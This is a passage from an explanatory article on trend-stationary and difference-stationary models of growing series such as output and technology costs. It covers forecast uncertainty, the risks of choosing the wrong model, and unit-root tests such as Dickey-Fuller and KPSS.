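# Trend-Stationary and Difference-Stationary Models of Economic, Technology and AI Series

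## Two explanations of the same upward line

Trend-stationary and difference-stationary models are two statistical descriptions of a quantity that grows over time, such as a country's output or the computing power used to train AI systems. Both describe growth at a steady average rate, with irregular departures from it. They differ in what happens after a departure. In a trend-stationary (TS) model, the series returns to a fixed path, so the effect of a bad year eventually disappears. A difference-stationary (DS) model has no such path, so the loss stays and growth continues from the lower level. Economists have argued over which model fits national output since *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series* (Nelson and Plosser, 1982) raised the question. Anyone who extends a line through a chart of technology costs or AI progress faces the same choice, which affects both the forecast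 and its uncertainty.

### Logarithms, shocks and stationarity

A quantity that grows 10% a year adds 10 units when it is at 100 and 1,000 units when it is at 10,000. On a chart with a linear scale, it curves upward and its early values look close to zero. On a natural logarithm scale, 10% growth adds the same amount at every level, ln 1.1 or about 0.095, so the curve becomes a straight line with a slope of about 0.095 per year.

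Logarithms also make setbacks comparable. A 20% fall subtracts 0.223 from the logarithm whatever the size of the series, and the 25% rise needed to undo it adds 0.223 back. For small changes, the change in the logarithm is close to the percentage change (a 3% rise adds 0.030), but for large changes the two differ more (a 100% rise adds 0.693). From here on, y(t) means the natural logarithm of the series in year t.

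Stock and Watson (1988), in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, define a stationary series as one whose distribution does not depend on time. Its average, its spread and the relationship between one year's value and the next are the same in every decade. A growing series is not stationary, because its average keeps rising, but one simple operation may make it stationary. The two models are named after that operation. Subtracting a fixed trend makes a trend-stationary series stationary. This does not work for a difference-stationary series, so the analyst has to take the changes from one year to the next.

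A shock is the part of a year's value that nobody could have predicted from the past of the series. This is not the same thing as a deviation from trend. Suppose that half of any gap between a series and its trend usually survives into the following year. If the series stood 10% below trend last year, the forecast for this year is 5% below. If it then comes in at 8% below, the deviation is 8% but the shock is only 3%, because the other 5% was expected. The surviving share, one half in this case, is the autoregressive coefficient. Writing u(t) for the deviation, n(t) for the shock and φ for the coefficient:

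u(t) = φ·u(t−1) + n(t)

When φ is 0, nothing carries over, and the deviations of different years are independent of one another.

### The two equations

The trend-stationary model with a straight trend is

y(t) = a + b·t + u(t), with u(t) stationary.

Here a is the starting level of the line, b is its slope, and u(t) is the deviation from the line in year t. The line depends only on the year, so shocks to the series do not move it.

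The simplest difference-stationary model is the random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

This year's value is last year's plus a constant, μ, and a random step. The constant is called the drift and is the average change per year. Stock and Watson's example is American real output, which grew by an average of 3.0% a year between 1951 and 1986. They point out that, unlike with a fixed trend, a random change in one period sets a new base from which the next period's growth starts.

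The DS equation has no line in it. One appears, though, when the equation runs forward from a starting value y(0):

y(1) = y(0) + μ + n(1)

y(2) = y(1) + μ + n(2) = y(0) + 2μ + n(1) + n(2)

y(t) = y(0) + μ·t + [n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)]

The random walk with drift is also a straight line plus another term, with its starting level y(0) in place of a and its drift μ in place of b. The two models differ only in the added term, which is a single stationary deviation in the TS model but the sum of all shocks since the series began, none of which fades, in the DS model. The shocks average zero, but their sum has no tendency to return to zero. After 25 independent yearly shocks, each with a standard deviation of 5%, the sum has a standard deviation of about 25%.

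*The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, a set of teaching notes from Southern Methodist University, plots 100 simulated observations from each model. Both series have a slope of 1 per period and random terms drawn from the same normal distribution, and both climb to about 100. The trend-stationary series crosses its trend line frequently, while the random walk wanders to one side and stays there for long stretches, a pattern the notes call "slow-turning".

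With 100 clean observations, you can tell the two apart by eye, but real series are often shorter, and their deviations from trend may fade slowly. The MathWorks documentation page *Trend-Stationary vs. Difference-Stationary Processes* cites the econometrician James Hamilton for the result that, for any finite amount of data, some fixed trend and some stochastic trend fit equally well.

### One shock through both models

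Take a series that grows 10% a year and stood exactly on its line last year. Everyone expects it to reach 100 this year. It comes in at 80, which is 20% below. The table gives the central forecast for the next five years, in ordinary units, on the assumption that the forecaster knows the line and the growth rate exactly. (Strictly, these are median forecasts, since the models work in logarithms.)

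| Year | The original line | TS, independent deviations | TS, coefficient 0.5 | DS, random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the shock) | 100.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 110.0 | 110.0 | 98.4 | 88.0 |
| 2 | 121.0 | 121.0 | 114.4 | 96.8 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 133.1 | 129.4 | 106.5 |
| 4 | 146.4 | 146.4 | 144.4 | 117.1 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 161.1 | 159.9 | 128.8 |

Under TS with independent deviations, the series grows 37.5% in year 1, which eliminates the shortfall, and 10% a year after that. With a coefficient of 0.5, the recovery takes longer. The series grows 23% in year 1, 16% in year 2 and 13% in year 3, and by year 5 it is less than 1% below the line. Under DS, the series grows 10% every year, so it stays 20% below its old line permanently and reaches each later level about 2.3 years later than it would have on that line.

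The two models differ in their point forecasts as well as in the uncertainty they attach to them, though many short accounts mention only the uncertainty. Even with uncertainty left out, the table's forecasts for year 5 range from 129 to 161. After a bad year, a forecaster who picks TS is predicting a boom, while one who picks DS is predicting ordinary growth from a lower start.

After good news, the two forecasts differ in the opposite direction. If the series had been at 125 instead of 80, TS with independent deviations would imply a fall to 110 the next year, while DS would imply a rise to 137.5.

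Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, write out the two forecasts in a form that makes the reason plain. For a forecast made in year T and looking h years ahead, they are, in the notation used here:

TS with independent deviations: a + b·(T + h)

DS: y(T) + μ·h

The TS forecast does not use the latest observation, y(T), because once the line is known, this year's value does not help predict next year's. The DS forecast starts from y(T), and older values add nothing to it. A TS model with a coefficient between 0 and 1 falls in between, since its forecast starts from y(T) and returns gradually to the line.

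The university lecture slides *Eco 4306 Economic and Business Forecasting Lecture 18* compare forecasts from both kinds of model for American output from 2010 to early 2017, after the recession of 2008–09. In the fixed-trend forecast, the recession's effect fades, while in the stochastic-trend forecast it is permanent. Output did not return to the old line. The root mean square error was $1,649 billion in 2009 dollars for the fixed-trend forecast and $905 billion for the stochastic-trend forecast.

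That is one recession in one country, and the slides recommend a formal test before concluding that the second forecast was better. They also mention that output may be trend-stationary, with the recession having shifted the trend line down. At the end of 2009, a forecaster would have had little way to tell a shifted trend line from a permanent shock.

### What a unit root is

The table's last two columns look like different models, but a single equation covers both. Start from the TS model, with deviations that follow u(t) = φ·u(t−1) + n(t), and work out the growth from one year to the next:

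y(t) − y(t−1) = b − (1 − φ)·u(t−1) + n(t)

Growth in any year is the normal rate b, plus a correction for last year's gap, plus a new shock. A share 1 − φ of the gap closes each year, so all of it closes when φ is 0 and half when φ is 0.5.

With a higher coefficient of 0.9, only a tenth of the gap (in logarithms) closes each year, so the gap takes between six and seven years to halve. The series that fell 20% below its line is still 12% below after five years and 7.5% below after ten. It is still trend-stationary because the shock eventually fades, but a forecaster looking five years ahead would hardly notice the fading.

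When the autoregressive coefficient φ is exactly 1, the correction term vanishes and leaves y(t) − y(t−1) = b + n(t), which is the random walk with drift, with b in place of μ. Statisticians say that such a series has a unit root. The root is the solution of 1 − φz = 0, which is z = 1/φ. It is 2 when φ is 0.5, about 1.11 when φ is 0.9, and 1 (hence "unit") when φ is 1.

As the coefficient approaches 1, the behavior of the series changes smoothly in some respects and abruptly in others. Notes from Reed College describe the random walk as the limiting case of a stationary autoregressive series as its coefficient goes to 1. Over a few years, coefficients of 0.99 and 1 give almost the same path. After five years, the example series is 19% below its line with a coefficient of 0.99 and 20% below it with a coefficient of 1.

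If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 5%, the long-run standard deviation of the deviations from trend is 5.8% when the coefficient is 0.5, about 11% when it is 0.9 and about 35% when it is 0.99. When the coefficient is 1, the deviations have no finite long-run standard deviation, so the series is no longer stationary around its trend line.

Campbell and Perron (1991) define the two models this way in *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, a survey of unit roots for macroeconomists. They split a series into a fixed trend and a "noise function", which is everything else. The unit root hypothesis concerns only the noise. If the noise is stationary, the series is TS. If the noise has one unit root and differencing it once makes it stationary, the series is DS. A rising line on a chart is therefore not evidence for either model, because both allow for the same fixed trend.

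Their definition also makes the DS class wider than the random walk. The yearly changes must be stationary but need not be independent, so a good year may tend to be followed by another. Campbell and Perron describe a measure of how much of a shock lasts, the ratio of its long-run effect to its immediate effect. This ratio is 1 for a random walk and 0 for every TS model, however slowly the shock fades. Other DS models can have a ratio below 1, where part of the shock fades and the rest stays, or above 1, where the effect grows over time.

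### Constant and widening intervals

The models also differ in their forecast intervals, the ranges meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. A common summary, which MathWorks gives without conditions, is that these intervals have constant width for a series with a fixed trend and widen over time for a series with a stochastic trend. Under the two equations, a TS forecast ten years ahead can miss only by that year's deviation from the trend, whereas a DS forecast can miss by the sum of ten years of shocks.

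The two models can estimate the same growth rate and still differ in how uncertain their forecasts are. The textbook section *Stochastic and deterministic trends* fits both to annual visitor numbers in Australia. Both estimate growth of about 0.17 million people a year, but the stochastic-trend model has much wider prediction intervals.

The summary is a fair first approximation, but it is exact only if the deviations are uncorrelated from year to year and the forecaster knows the coefficients of the line with certainty. The SMU notes state both conditions before deriving the constant interval, but real data seldom meet either one.

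When the deviations are not independent, the width of a TS interval changes with the horizon. It starts narrow, because the latest gap helps predict next year's, then widens as the gap becomes less informative about later years, and levels off at the ordinary spread of the series around its line. Clements and Hendry therefore use the more careful word "bounded" for the TS case. With a coefficient of 0.9, the widening continues for a decade or more, so over the horizons most forecasters care about, a TS interval can look much like a DS interval.

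Assuming that the line is known matters even more for a short series. A forecaster has to estimate the slope from past data, and a small error in the slope becomes a large forecast error far ahead, whichever model is true. Clements and Hendry credit Michael Sampson with showing in 1991 that this effect makes the variance of the forecast error grow with the square of the horizon in both models when the sample length is fixed.

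## How forecast errors grow with the horizon

A forecast from either model can be wrong because future shocks push the series off its expected path, and because the forecaster estimated that path from limited past data. These two kinds of error grow with the horizon at different rates, so it helps to calculate them separately and then add them.

### Future shocks alone

Suppose the forecaster knows a, b and μ exactly. In the TS model with independent deviations, the forecast error is then the deviation u(T + h), which has variance σ² at every horizon. If the deviations are normal, the 95% interval is the forecast ± 1.96σ, whether the forecast is for next year or fifty years ahead.

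In the DS model, the error is the sum of the next h shocks. The variances of independent shocks add up, so

variance of the DS error = h·K²

The standard deviation is therefore K·√h. An interval for four years ahead is twice as wide as an interval for one year ahead.

The TS model with autoregressive deviations needs one more step. Running u(t) = φ·u(t−1) + n(t) forward from year T gives

u(T+h) = φ^h·u(T) + [n(T+h) + φ·n(T+h−1) + … + φ^(h−1)·n(T+1)]

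The forecaster can see u(T), so the first term goes into the forecast and only the bracket is error. With s as the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, its variance is

s²·[1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^(2h−2)] = σ²·(1 − φ^(2h))

where σ² = s²/(1 − φ²) is the long-run variance of the deviations. The variance starts at s², rises every year and never exceeds σ². If φ is 1, every term in the sum is 1, the sum is h, and the DS result comes back.

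The next table gives the standard deviation of the forecast error when yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 5%.

| Years ahead | TS, independent | TS, coefficient 0.5 | TS, coefficient 0.9 | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 5.8% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 5.8% | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 5.8% | 11.4% | 22.4% |

At five years, the forecast error of a TS model with a coefficient of 0.9 is much closer to that of the random walk than to that of the TS model with independent deviations. The random walk's error takes about twenty years to reach twice that of the TS model with a coefficient of 0.9.

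The teaching notes *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals* claim that most economists find the constant-width interval too optimistic, because outcomes fall outside it far more than 5% of the time. The notes give no data for this, but Stock and Watson provide an example. They fitted one line to American output per head for 1951–59 and another to 1960–69, extended both into the 1980s, and drew bands around them that would have been roughly 95% intervals if output were stationary around a line. The two forecasts were far from each other and from actual output, which fell outside the bands. Stock and Watson call such forecasts "simple, intuitively appealing, and wrong". A fixed trend that became steeper around 1960 and flatter in the early 1970s would have produced much the same failure, so the example is stronger evidence against the constant-width interval than for a random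 walk.

### Adding the error in the estimated trend

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift, and the natural estimate is the average of the m past changes. When the changes are added up, all the intermediate values cancel:

estimated drift = [y(T) − y(T−m)] / m

Only the first and last observations matter. The estimate is off by the average of m past shocks, which has variance K²/m. Since the forecast adds the drift once for every year ahead, an error in it enters the forecast h times and contributes h²·K²/m to the variance. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the two variances add:

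variance of the DS error = K²·(h + h²/m)

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives this formula to study technology costs. The h term inside the bracket comes from accumulated shocks, and the h²/m term comes from uncertainty about the drift. The two terms are equal when h = m, meaning the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. With 15 past changes, drift uncertainty makes up 25% of the variance at five years, 40% at ten and 50% at fifteen.

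For the TS model, the forecaster fits a line by least squares. The fitted line passes through the average of the data at the mean date, and it can be wrong in two ways. Its height at the mean date has variance σ²/T. Its slope has variance σ²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of squared deviations of the dates from their mean, and the slope error is multiplied by the distance between the forecast date and the mean date. These two errors are uncorrelated. Adding the forecast year's own deviation gives

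variance of the TS error = σ²·[1 + 1/T + (distance from the mean date)²/Sxx]

For consecutive years, the distance is h + (T − 1)/2 and Sxx is T·(T² − 1)/12.

Both formulas now contain a term in h², so both variances eventually grow with the square of the horizon, as Sampson (1991) showed in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*. The width of a TS interval stays bounded only if the trend line is known rather than estimated.

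The two models differ in long-run uncertainty because their coefficients on h² are very different. The coefficient is K²/m for DS and about 12σ²/T³ for TS. Doubling the length of the record halves the DS coefficient but divides the TS coefficient by eight. A longer record gives the fitted line more points and spreads them over a longer baseline, so a deviation of a given size tilts the line less. In a random walk, a longer baseline also contains more accumulated shocks, which cancels much of the benefit.

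Sampson's result also holds only when the sample size is fixed. Clements and Hendry show that if the sample grows with the horizon, however slowly, the DS variance eventually becomes far larger than the TS variance, much as it does when the parameters are known.

Long-range intervals are also sensitive to the prior distribution over the coefficients that a Bayesian forecaster starts from. Koop, Osiewalski and Steel, in *Bayesian Long-Run Prediction in Time Series Models*, provide a Bayesian counterpart to Sampson's analysis. They find that two priors can lead to nearly the same estimates but very different long-run predictions, so the data may provide little evidence about the assumption that matters most at long horizons.

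### An example with 16 annual observations

Suppose a series has 16 annual observations, and therefore 15 yearly changes, and the changes in its logarithm have a standard deviation of 0.3. Under DS, K is 0.3. Under TS with independent deviations, each change is b + u(t) − u(t−1), which has variance 2σ², so σ is 0.3/√2, or about 0.212. The same observed volatility therefore implies a smaller σ than K, even before accounting for the horizon.

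For a forecast ten years ahead, the DS variance is 0.09 × (10 + 100/15) = 1.5. The standard error is √1.5 = 1.22, so the 95% interval for y extends 1.96 standard errors, or 2.40, on either side of the forecast. Since y is a logarithm, the interval in the original units runs from about one eleventh of the median forecast to about eleven times it (e^2.40 ≈ 11).

For the TS model, the mean date lies 7.5 years before the last observation and Sxx is 340. The variance is 0.045 × (1 + 1/16 + 17.5²/340) = 0.088, which gives a factor of about 1.8. The table below repeats the calculation for other horizons, with and without the estimation error.

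| Years ahead | TS, line known | TS, line estimated | DS, drift known | DS, drift estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 11 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 25 |

One year ahead, the choice of model hardly affects the width of the forecast interval. Ten years ahead, the TS interval covers values within a factor of 1.8 of the forecast and the DS interval covers those within a factor of 11, although both models are fitted to the same 16 observations. The h² terms do not close this gap at any practical horizon, because the coefficient on h² is about 45 times larger for DS. The TS interval takes about 97 years to become as wide as the DS interval is after ten.

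These factors use normal quantiles and assume σ and K are known. A forecaster who also has to estimate the variance should use Student's t distribution, as Farmer and Lafond do. They also derive a correction for autocorrelated steps. With 14 degrees of freedom, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.14. The ten-year factor rises from 11 to about 14 for DS and from 1.8 to 1.9 for TS, so the extra uncertainty has a much larger effect on the DS interval, which is already wider.

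### The cost of choosing the wrong model

The comparison so far has assumed that each model is true of the series it forecasts. Clements and Hendry call this comparison artificial because a given series comes from at most one of the two processes. A forecaster needs to know how both models perform on the same series.

Suppose first that the series is TS with independent deviations and the forecaster uses the DS model. The forecast starts from the latest observation, and so carries forward a deviation u(T) that will be gone next year. With a known growth rate, the error is u(T+h) − u(T). Its variance is 2σ² at every horizon, twice that of the correct model. Estimating the drift raises it to

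2σ²·(1 + h/m + h²/m²)

The forecaster believes the series is a random walk with K² = 2σ², and so will state a variance of 2σ²·(h + h²/m). At ten years in the 16-point example, the stated variance is about eight times the true one. This makes the interval much too wide, though the forecast itself is not especially bad.

Now suppose that the series is a random walk and the forecaster fits a line. The forecast starts from the line rather than from the latest observation, so it misses by whatever gap has opened up between them, which will not close. The new shocks and the error in the slope come on top. For a reasonably long sample, Clements and Hendry's results give a variance of about

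K²·[2T/15 + 6h/5 + 6h²/(5T)]

The first term is the variance of the current gap. When the sample is long, it makes the line a very poor short-range forecast. With 200 observations, the line's mean squared error one step ahead is about 28 times that of the DS model. As the horizon grows, the gap matters less and the ratio falls towards 6/5.

Estimation error improves the forecast here. If the forecaster knew the true starting value and drift and used them in the TS model, the line would start from y(0) and would not adjust to later observations. A fitted line partly follows the series, so it ends closer to the latest observation.

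For the 16-point example, the next table compares the 95% factor that the forecaster would state with the factor needed to contain 95% of outcomes 1, 5 and 10 years ahead. The figures are calculated for a sample of exactly 16 points, with the estimated variances at roughly their average values.

| True process | Model used | Stated factors | Factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS | TS | 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 | 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 |
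| TS | DS | 1.8, 4.6, 11 | 1.8, 2.0, 2.3 |
| DS | DS | 1.8, 4.6, 11 | 1.8, 4.6, 11 |
| DS | TS | 2.1, 2.2, 2.5 | 2.7, 5.9, 14 |

The stated factors in the last row are higher than those in the first row (1.6 to 1.8) because a line fitted to a random walk leaves larger residuals than a line fitted to independent deviations. They are still far too small, so the nominal 95% interval would contain roughly 85% of outcomes one year ahead, 60% at five years and 50% at ten.

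In both rows where the model is wrong, the interval suffers much more than the forecast. For a random walk ten years ahead, an accurate interval would need a factor of 14 around the fitted line and 11 around the DS forecast, so the line is only modestly less accurate. But the forecaster using the line states a factor of 2.5. How much this matters depends on how the forecast is used. An interval that is too wide can make a fairly predictable series look impossible to forecast, while one that is too narrow leaves people unprepared for outcomes that happen half the time.

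Clements and Hendry checked their formulas by simulation. They took typical parameter values from British national income between 1870 and 1993, generated artificial series from each process, and fitted both models to samples of 20 to 200 observations. Each experiment had 10,000 replications and forecasts up to 200 steps ahead. The results closely matched the formulas, including the doubling of the mean squared error when the process is TS and its parameters are known.

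Further simulations made each process behave more like the other, and the true model sometimes forecast less accurately than the wrong one. When the process was TS with a coefficient of 0.9 and the sample had fewer than 50 observations, the DS model gave more accurate forecasts than the correct TS model. The DS model has one parameter to estimate and the TS model has three, and with so few data the benefit of estimating fewer parameters outweighed the benefit of using the correct model. For a DS process in which 90% of each shock reversed in the following period, the TS model forecast better in samples of fewer than 100 observations. With a short series, the wrong model may therefore be more accurate, at least for point forecasts.

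They also tried both models on the British income data, forecasting 25, 50, 75 and 100 years ahead. The conventional 95% intervals were generally too narrow for TS and too wide for DS. The TS forecasts were more accurate than the DS forecasts at 75 and 100 years, but less accurate at 25 and 50. This is a single historical series, and the long-horizon comparisons rest on few observations, but the results illustrate that a wider interval does not necessarily reflect the uncertainty better.

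### Why a good fit gives no warning

Fitting a trend regression to data from a random walk produces neither a large standard error on the slope nor a poor fit, so you can't detect the mistake from either one.

In a random walk, each shock moves every later observation. A shock with k observations before it and T − k after it changes the fitted slope by k·(T − k)/(2·Sxx) times its size, so shocks near the middle of the sample tilt the line most. Squaring these weights and adding them up gives

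true variance of the slope ≈ 6K²/(5T)

This is 20% more than the variance of the simple average of past changes, which is where the long-run ratio of 6/5 came from.

Regression software calculates something else. It divides the variance of the residuals by Sxx, a formula that assumes independent deviations. The residuals of a random walk around its fitted line have an average variance of about K²·T/15, and Sxx is about T³/12, so

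conventional variance of the slope ≈ 0.8K²/T²

The true variance is larger by a factor of 1.5T, so the standard error is too small by a factor of √(1.5T). This factor grows with the number of observations, from a little under 5 with 16 observations to about 12 with 100.

Clements and Hendry simulated this case with 100 observations, growth of 2.5% per period and shocks with a standard deviation of 5%. The average standard error reported for the slope was 0.043 percentage points, while the estimates actually varied with a standard deviation of 0.515 points. A forecaster would have put the growth rate within about 0.1 points of the truth, when the real margin was about 1 point. (Their text gives the conventional variance as 6K²/T², which uses the spread of the series around its true trend instead of the smaller spread around the fitted line. That would imply a standard error of 0.12 points.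 The simulated figure fits 0.8K²/T².)

The opposite mistake, fitting the DS model to TS data, overstated the uncertainty in the drift. The reported standard error was 0.708 points, but the actual variation was only 0.072. The conventional formula treats the yearly changes as independent, whereas in TS data a high year tends to produce a rise followed by a fall, so the changes largely cancel in the average.

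R², the share of the variation around the mean that the line accounts for, gives no better warning. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, regressed random walks with no drift on time. The series had no trend, but R² was still around 0.44, whatever the length of the sample. The residuals had only about 14% as much variation as the original series. Least squares picks the line closest to the data, and a random walk usually ends some distance from where it started, so a sloping line fits it fairly well.

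Drift raises R² further. In the 16-point example, suppose the series grows by 0.5 a year in logarithms, or about 65%. R² will typically be about 0.98 if the series is a random walk and about 0.99 if it is TS with independent deviations. In both cases nearly all the variation comes from growth, which the two models share, so only the small remainder could distinguish them. A close fit to a straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore mostly shows that growth has been fast relative to the noise.

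The residuals can also mislead. Because the fitted line passes through the middle of the data, a random walk has to cross it, and on a chart this looks like a return to trend. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, show that the residuals appear to move in cycles, with a typical period of 0.83 times the length of the sample. An analyst would find a cycle of about 13 years in 16 years of data, but one of more than 40 years in 50 years of data from the same process. In their later paper, Nelson and Kang add that the residuals of two unrelated random walks tend to be correlated, so the false cycles may seem to have a cause. Standard tests for a trend are strongly biased towards finding one, and the common Cochrane–Orcutt correction for autocorrelation removes only part of the bias.

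Durlauf and Phillips (1986), in *Trends Versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, worked out the theory behind these simulation results. Marmol (1997), in *Fractional Integration Versus Trend Stationarity in Time Series Analysis*, summarizes what happens as the sample grows. The estimated slope converges to the true drift, so the line still has some use as an estimate of average growth. But the t-statistic for the slope grows without limit even when the true drift is zero, and R² does not shrink towards zero. Adding a drift to the random walk doesn't change the theory, because it only adds a straight line that the regression can fit.

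The Durbin–Watson statistic, a common regression statistic, can help detect when a line has been fitted to a random walk. It divides the sum of squared changes in the residuals by the sum of squared residuals. It is close to 2 when the residuals are independent and falls towards 0 when each residual is close to the one before. For a line fitted to a random walk it is roughly 15/T, where T is the number of observations. With 100 observations that is about 0.15, which is clearly low, but with 16 it is nearer to 1, which is much weaker evidence of a problem. A low value also does not prove that the series is a random walk, because slowly fading deviations from a fixed trend produce one too.

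## Testing for a unit root, and why short series rarely settle it

A good fit cannot show which model is right, so econometricians use tests designed for the purpose. David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published the best known one in 1979. It checks whether a year's growth depends on the previous year's level. Growth in a TS series tends to be faster after a year below the trend line and slower after a year above it, while in a random walk the previous year's level does not affect growth.

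### The Dickey–Fuller test

The analyst cannot fit the TS growth equation, b − (1 − φ)·u(t−1) + n(t), directly, because the gap u(t−1) depends on the unknown a and b. But the gap is just y(t−1) minus the line, and substituting that into the equation gives a regression on things the analyst can observe:

y(t) − y(t−1) = c + d·t + γ·y(t−1) + n(t)

Here γ is φ − 1, d is b·(1 − φ), and c is a constant that depends on a, b and φ. The analyst fits this equation by least squares, divides the estimate of γ by its standard error, and compares the result with a critical value.

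The null hypothesis is that γ is 0, so φ is 1. Then d is also 0 and c equals b, which leaves the random walk with drift. The alternative is that γ is negative, so only a sufficiently negative test statistic is evidence against the unit root. The regression needs the d·t term, even though it vanishes under the null, because without it the test could only detect a return to a constant level, and a series that grows around a line has no constant level to return to.

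The statistic looks like an ordinary t-statistic but does not follow the t distribution. The usual theory assumes that the spread of the explanatory variable settles down as observations accumulate. Under the null, the explanatory variable y(t−1) is a random walk, so its spread keeps growing and varies greatly between samples. Fitting a trend line to a random walk also makes the series appear to return to that line. As a result, the estimate of γ is nearly always negative even when the true value is 0. In large samples the statistic averages about −2.2. An analyst who used the ordinary 5% critical value of −1.65 would reject a true random walk about three-quarters of the time.

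The correct critical values come from simulation. For the version with a trend, the 5% value is −3.60 with 25 observations, −3.50 with 50, −3.45 with 100 and −3.41 in very large samples. The 1% value is −4.38 with 25 observations and −4.04 with 100.

*The Uncertain Unit Root in Real GNP* (Rudebusch, 1993) applied the test to quarterly American output per head from 1948 to 1988. The estimate of γ was about −0.07 and the statistic was −2.98. Under the ordinary t distribution, this statistic would reject the unit root at the 1% level. But the 10% critical value from Dickey and Fuller's distribution is −3.12, so the test does not reject the unit root even at that level.

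### Lagged changes

The basic regression assumes that the shocks n(t) are independent, which a DS series does not require. The augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test allows for dependence by adding p earlier changes to the right-hand side:

y(t) − y(t−1) = c + d·t + γ·y(t−1) + δ₁·[y(t−1) − y(t−2)] + … + δₚ·[y(t−p) − y(t−p−1)] + n(t)

The null hypothesis, the statistic and the large-sample critical values stay the same. Rudebusch's regression included one lagged change.

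If the test includes too few lags, autocorrelation remains in the errors and the test rejects true unit roots too often or, in some cases, too rarely, but including too many reduces its power. In a series of 16 observations, four lags leave only 11 usable changes to estimate seven coefficients. Analysts usually start with many lags and drop the insignificant ones, or use an information criterion that penalizes extra coefficients.

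The choice of lag length matters most when each shock largely reverses in the following period. Amano and van Norden (1992), in *Unit-Root Tests and the Burden of Proof*, simulated unit-root series in which 80% of each shock reversed one period later. An ADF test with four lags, designed to reject a true unit root in 5% of trials, rejected it in 16% with 50 observations, 28% with 100 and 36% with 200. More data made the error more frequent because the number of lags stayed at four. Ng and Perron (2001), in *Lag Length Selection and the Construction of Unit Root Tests*, developed a way of choosing lags with this kind of series in mind.

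Such series can arise from ordinary measurement noise. When a random walk is observed with independent noise, the reversal is 80% if the standard deviation of the walk's yearly steps is about 22% of the noise's standard deviation. An analyst with a noisy series may therefore reject the unit root because the noise fades, even though shocks to the underlying quantity are permanent.

### The KPSS test

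The Dickey–Fuller test rejects a unit root only when there is strong evidence against it, so a failure to reject may mean only that the series contains little information. *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity Against the Alternative of Unit Root*, by Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt, made this point about the many economic series in which economists had found unit roots. The published version, *Testing the null hypothesis of stationarity* (1992), added a fourth author, Yongcheol Shin, and its test is called KPSS after the four surnames.

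KPSS takes TS as its null hypothesis instead of a unit root. It models the series as the sum of a fixed trend, a random walk and a stationary error. Under the null, the random walk's steps have zero variance, so the random walk stays constant and the series is TS.

To calculate the statistic, the analyst fits a straight line, takes the residuals e(t), and adds them up from the start of the sample, so that S(t) = e(1) + … + e(t). Then

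KPSS = [S(1)² + S(2)² + … + S(T)²] / (T² · long-run variance of the residuals)

If the series keeps crossing its trend line, positive and negative residuals soon cancel and the running sums stay small. If it stays on one side for long stretches, the sums become large. The test rejects the null when the statistic exceeds a critical value, which for the version with a trend is 0.119 at the 10% level, 0.146 at 5% and 0.216 at 1%. The software company Estima applies the test to the logarithm of British household consumption, using 160 quarterly observations from 1961 to 2000. The statistic is 0.203, which rejects trend stationarity at the 5% level but not at 1%.

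The long-run variance in the denominator adjusts for deviations that last more than one period. It is the variance of the residuals plus weighted covariances between residuals up to q periods apart. The analyst chooses q, which is 10 in the Estima example.

Amano and van Norden's simulations show how much the test's results depend on q. Their version tests for stationarity around a constant, without a trend. With 50 observations from a stationary series with a coefficient of 0.85, the 5% test wrongly rejected stationarity in 82% of trials when q was 0, 29% when it was 4 and 13% when it was 8. But raising q from 0 to 8 also reduced the share of real random walks that the test detected from 96% to 46%.

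More data does not solve the first problem if q stays fixed. With q at 4, the false rejection rate rose from 29% with 50 observations to 37% with 200. *Size Distortions of Tests of the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity* (Caner and Kilian, 2000) also found that tests using conventional critical values can reject stationarity far too often when a stationary series is highly persistent, which is when an analyst most needs the test.

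### Reading the two results together

Because the tests have opposite null hypotheses, using both gives four possible outcomes:

| | KPSS does not reject trend stationarity | KPSS rejects trend stationarity |
|---|---|---|
| **ADF rejects the unit root** | Evidence for TS | Conflict: at least one true null rejected, or a model that omits something |
| **ADF does not reject the unit root** | Too little information to decide | Evidence for DS |

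Using both tests can reveal that a series is uninformative, instead of treating it as having a unit root by default. But agreement between the tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single shift in an otherwise fixed trend can also produce the difference-stationary result. Perron raised this objection to the standard findings on economic output.

Amano and van Norden measured how often each outcome occurs. They generated 10,000 series from a stationary process with a coefficient of 0.85 and 10,000 from a random walk, then tested them with four lags and 5% critical values. The table combines the two inconclusive outcomes.

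| True process | Observations | Both indicate a unit root | Both indicate stationarity | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 0.85 | 50 | 28% | 10% | 62% |
| Coefficient 0.85 | 100 | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Coefficient 0.85 | 200 | 5% | 61% | 34% |
| Random walk | 50 | 64% | 3% | 33% |
| Random walk | 100 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| Random walk | 200 | 92% | 1% | 7% |

With 50 observations from the stationary process, the tests were usually inconclusive, and when they agreed, they were wrong nearly three times out of four. If an analyst initially thought the two processes were equally likely, a joint finding of a unit root would raise the probability of a random walk from 50% to only 70% with 50 observations, and to about 94% with 200.

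### How much data a test needs

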